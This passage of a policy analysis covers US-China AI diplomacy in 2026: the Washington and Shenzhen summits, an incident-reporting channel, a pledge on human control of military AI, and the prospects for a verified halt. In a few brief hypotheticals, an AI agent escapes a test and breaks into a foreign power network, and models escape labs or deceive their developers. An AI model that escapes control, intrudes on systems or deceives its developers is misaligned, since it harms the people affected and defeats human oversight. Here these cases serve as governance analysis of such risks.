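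The nearest thing to a direct test came on 8 December, when a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry whether China would agree to slow AI down as Amodei had proposed (Yicai, *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？*, 2026). Amodei opposed a pause by American companies alone, but thought everyone should pause if they could agree to do so globally and verifiably, with China included. Mao Ning, a ministry spokeswoman, neither accepted nor rejected the idea. She said governments should regulate AI to the right degree and promptly improve measures against loss of control, and that China supported talks at the United Nations and similar bodies.

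Mao's answer suggests that Chinese diplomats accept loss of control as a reason for regulation but are not ready to endorse a slowdown. Many of the American security professionals in the IST survey held roughly the same position. Mao mentioned loss of control although the question hadn't used the phrase, and she could easily have called a pause an American trick to hold China back. An American official could read her answer as a polite refusal, but spokespeople rarely announce new policies in answer to a reporter.

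Chinese officials avoid describing AI as a race, at least to foreigners. In mid-November, a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about an AI declaration that the United States had reportedly signed with nine other countries. According to Jiemian's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026), she called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to ideological divisions and closed, exclusive groups.

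A country that was behind and wanted to buy American chips would also say this. Even if China isn't yet racing to build superintelligence, its aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 gives its officials a reason to refuse limits that would freeze the present ranking.

All of these statements come from Xi, diplomats and civilian regulators. Winning a halt through security establishments would also require the Chinese armed forces and intelligence agencies to accept the halt, or at least not undermine it. Xi chairs the commission that commands the armed forces, so his opinion counts for more than any general's, but an American campaigner has no obvious way to brief him.

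### The September summit

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, two weeks after researchers at American AI companies had publicly warned that AI might kill everyone. He told Trump that their countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to keep AI development under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) calls this the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed such warnings. Trump had earlier posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which suggested that he would keep resisting new restrictions.

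The United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the separate descriptions the two governments published of what they had agreed. The governments later gave separate accounts of the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen.

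| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the dialogue | "Super Intelligence (SI)", Trump's name for all AI | AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| AI at the November meeting | People must take part in military decisions | The two countries should coordinate on AI risks and keep AI under human control |

The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese text doesn't use the term.

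The incident channel could reduce the security dilemma in one case. Suppose an American AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company's network. Chinese officials would probably suspect an American cyberattack and might retaliate. A quick message explaining the accident could prevent retaliation if they believed it. But a government could also use the channel to pass off a real attack as an accident, so the message would need supporting evidence.

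Nobody has publicly explained how the channel will work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for an alert, or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, added that the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

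Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) reports that a journalist asked whether Beijing was changing its position. The journalist said China had long favoured international rules on ethics and human control, but the new arrangement resembled the narrower American idea of safety talks and alerts. Guo Jiakun, another ministry spokesman, replied that the United Nations should remain the main forum and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States.

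### What the dialogue had produced by late November

American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI before the summit, during trade talks that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as candid and constructive. This may be why both governments promised a "next" exchange. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week to advance the dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the plan included no commitment to slow AI development.

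Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Trump told other leaders at the summit that he opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

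Bessent then announced the main result on AI, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions". The first rule would require a person to be involved when a drone picks a target, while the second might cover only the order to start an offensive. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

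The official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), doesn't mention the military agreement. It reports that Xi repeated his call for human control of AI, and that Trump named "super intelligence" alongside farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation, as if it were mainly a trade matter.

The leaders met by November as planned, but neither Bessent's account of the trip nor the Chinese account describes a separate session of the dialogue or any exchange of testing methods. Officials may have held a session without publicising it.

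The military agreement could prevent some terrible accidents if both armed forces follow it. It has little to do with a halt, because a superintelligence could escape from a commercial laboratory even if no one had put it in charge of a weapon. Bessent said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that the two countries' contest for AI supremacy wouldn't affect it.

### Whether arms control could cover advanced AI

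The scholars in Perry World House's collection broadly agree that traditional arms control is a poor fit for AGI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone", where military and civilian uses look alike and inspectors would have to see too many other secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe instead propose an "AI cartel", in which leading states and companies would agree on standards that make military AI recognisable, such as watermarks that others can check, separate hardware or particular safety procedures. Vaynman and Volpe think companies would join to keep access to valuable markets, charge governments more for approved products and get public help with the cost of complying.

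A cartel might help enforce the Shenzhen agreement, since a rule about military AI is easier to check if outsiders can identify military systems. It would do much less for a halt, because a company could build a superintelligence, correctly label it as civilian and comply with every standard. The cartel would also need Chinese members from the start, or Beijing would see it as another closed group.

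The scholars' pessimism about arms control may not apply to a separate superintelligence project, which Katzke and Futerman thought would be easier to inspect. A halt would still need reliable verification, and American officials who remember the secret Soviet breach of the biological weapons ban would insist on it. But both governments would have to agree to a halt before inspectors could verify it.

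### A shared fear or a substitute for limits

An optimist could see the beginnings of a shared fear. The Chinese government has mentioned human control of AI in its accounts of two summits in two months. In mid-September Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a conspiracy, but later that month he agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents. Governments would have little need for such a channel if they thought AI always did what its owners wanted. Soviet leaders took five years to accept limits on missile defences, so it would be early to expect much from two months of talks about AI.

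A sceptic could reply that the talks let both leaders appear responsible while they keep competing. They have agreed to talk, warn each other and keep people involved in military decisions, but none of this requires a company in either country to cancel a training run. Washington tightened its chip controls the same week Trump and Xi met. Kreps told ABC News that both countries have an interest in avoiding catastrophe but have also declared AI valuable for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

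The sceptic has the better case so far. Both governments have accepted measures that require them to give up little, and Trump has openly rejected the kind of rules that a halt would need. Xi's words are more encouraging, but a country that is behind can more easily call for restraint, and his government passed up a chance to endorse even a verified slowdown. The talks could also delay limits if officials cite them whenever someone asks what they are doing about AI.

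The talks could still help advocates. Officials who compare test results might discover that models in both countries deceive their developers in similar ways, and Chinese officials might trust a finding from their own laboratory more than an American warning. This could spread fear of the technology without spreading fear of the other country, but only if the two sides exchanged real results, including embarrassing ones.

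Reports through the incident channel would be better evidence of a shared fear than another speech. If either government reported that one of its own country's models had escaped, it would be admitting to a rival that its companies can lose control. Both governments would have reasons to keep such an incident quiet, including embarrassment and the fear of revealing what their best models can do. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. They could agree there on which incidents each side must report, without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.
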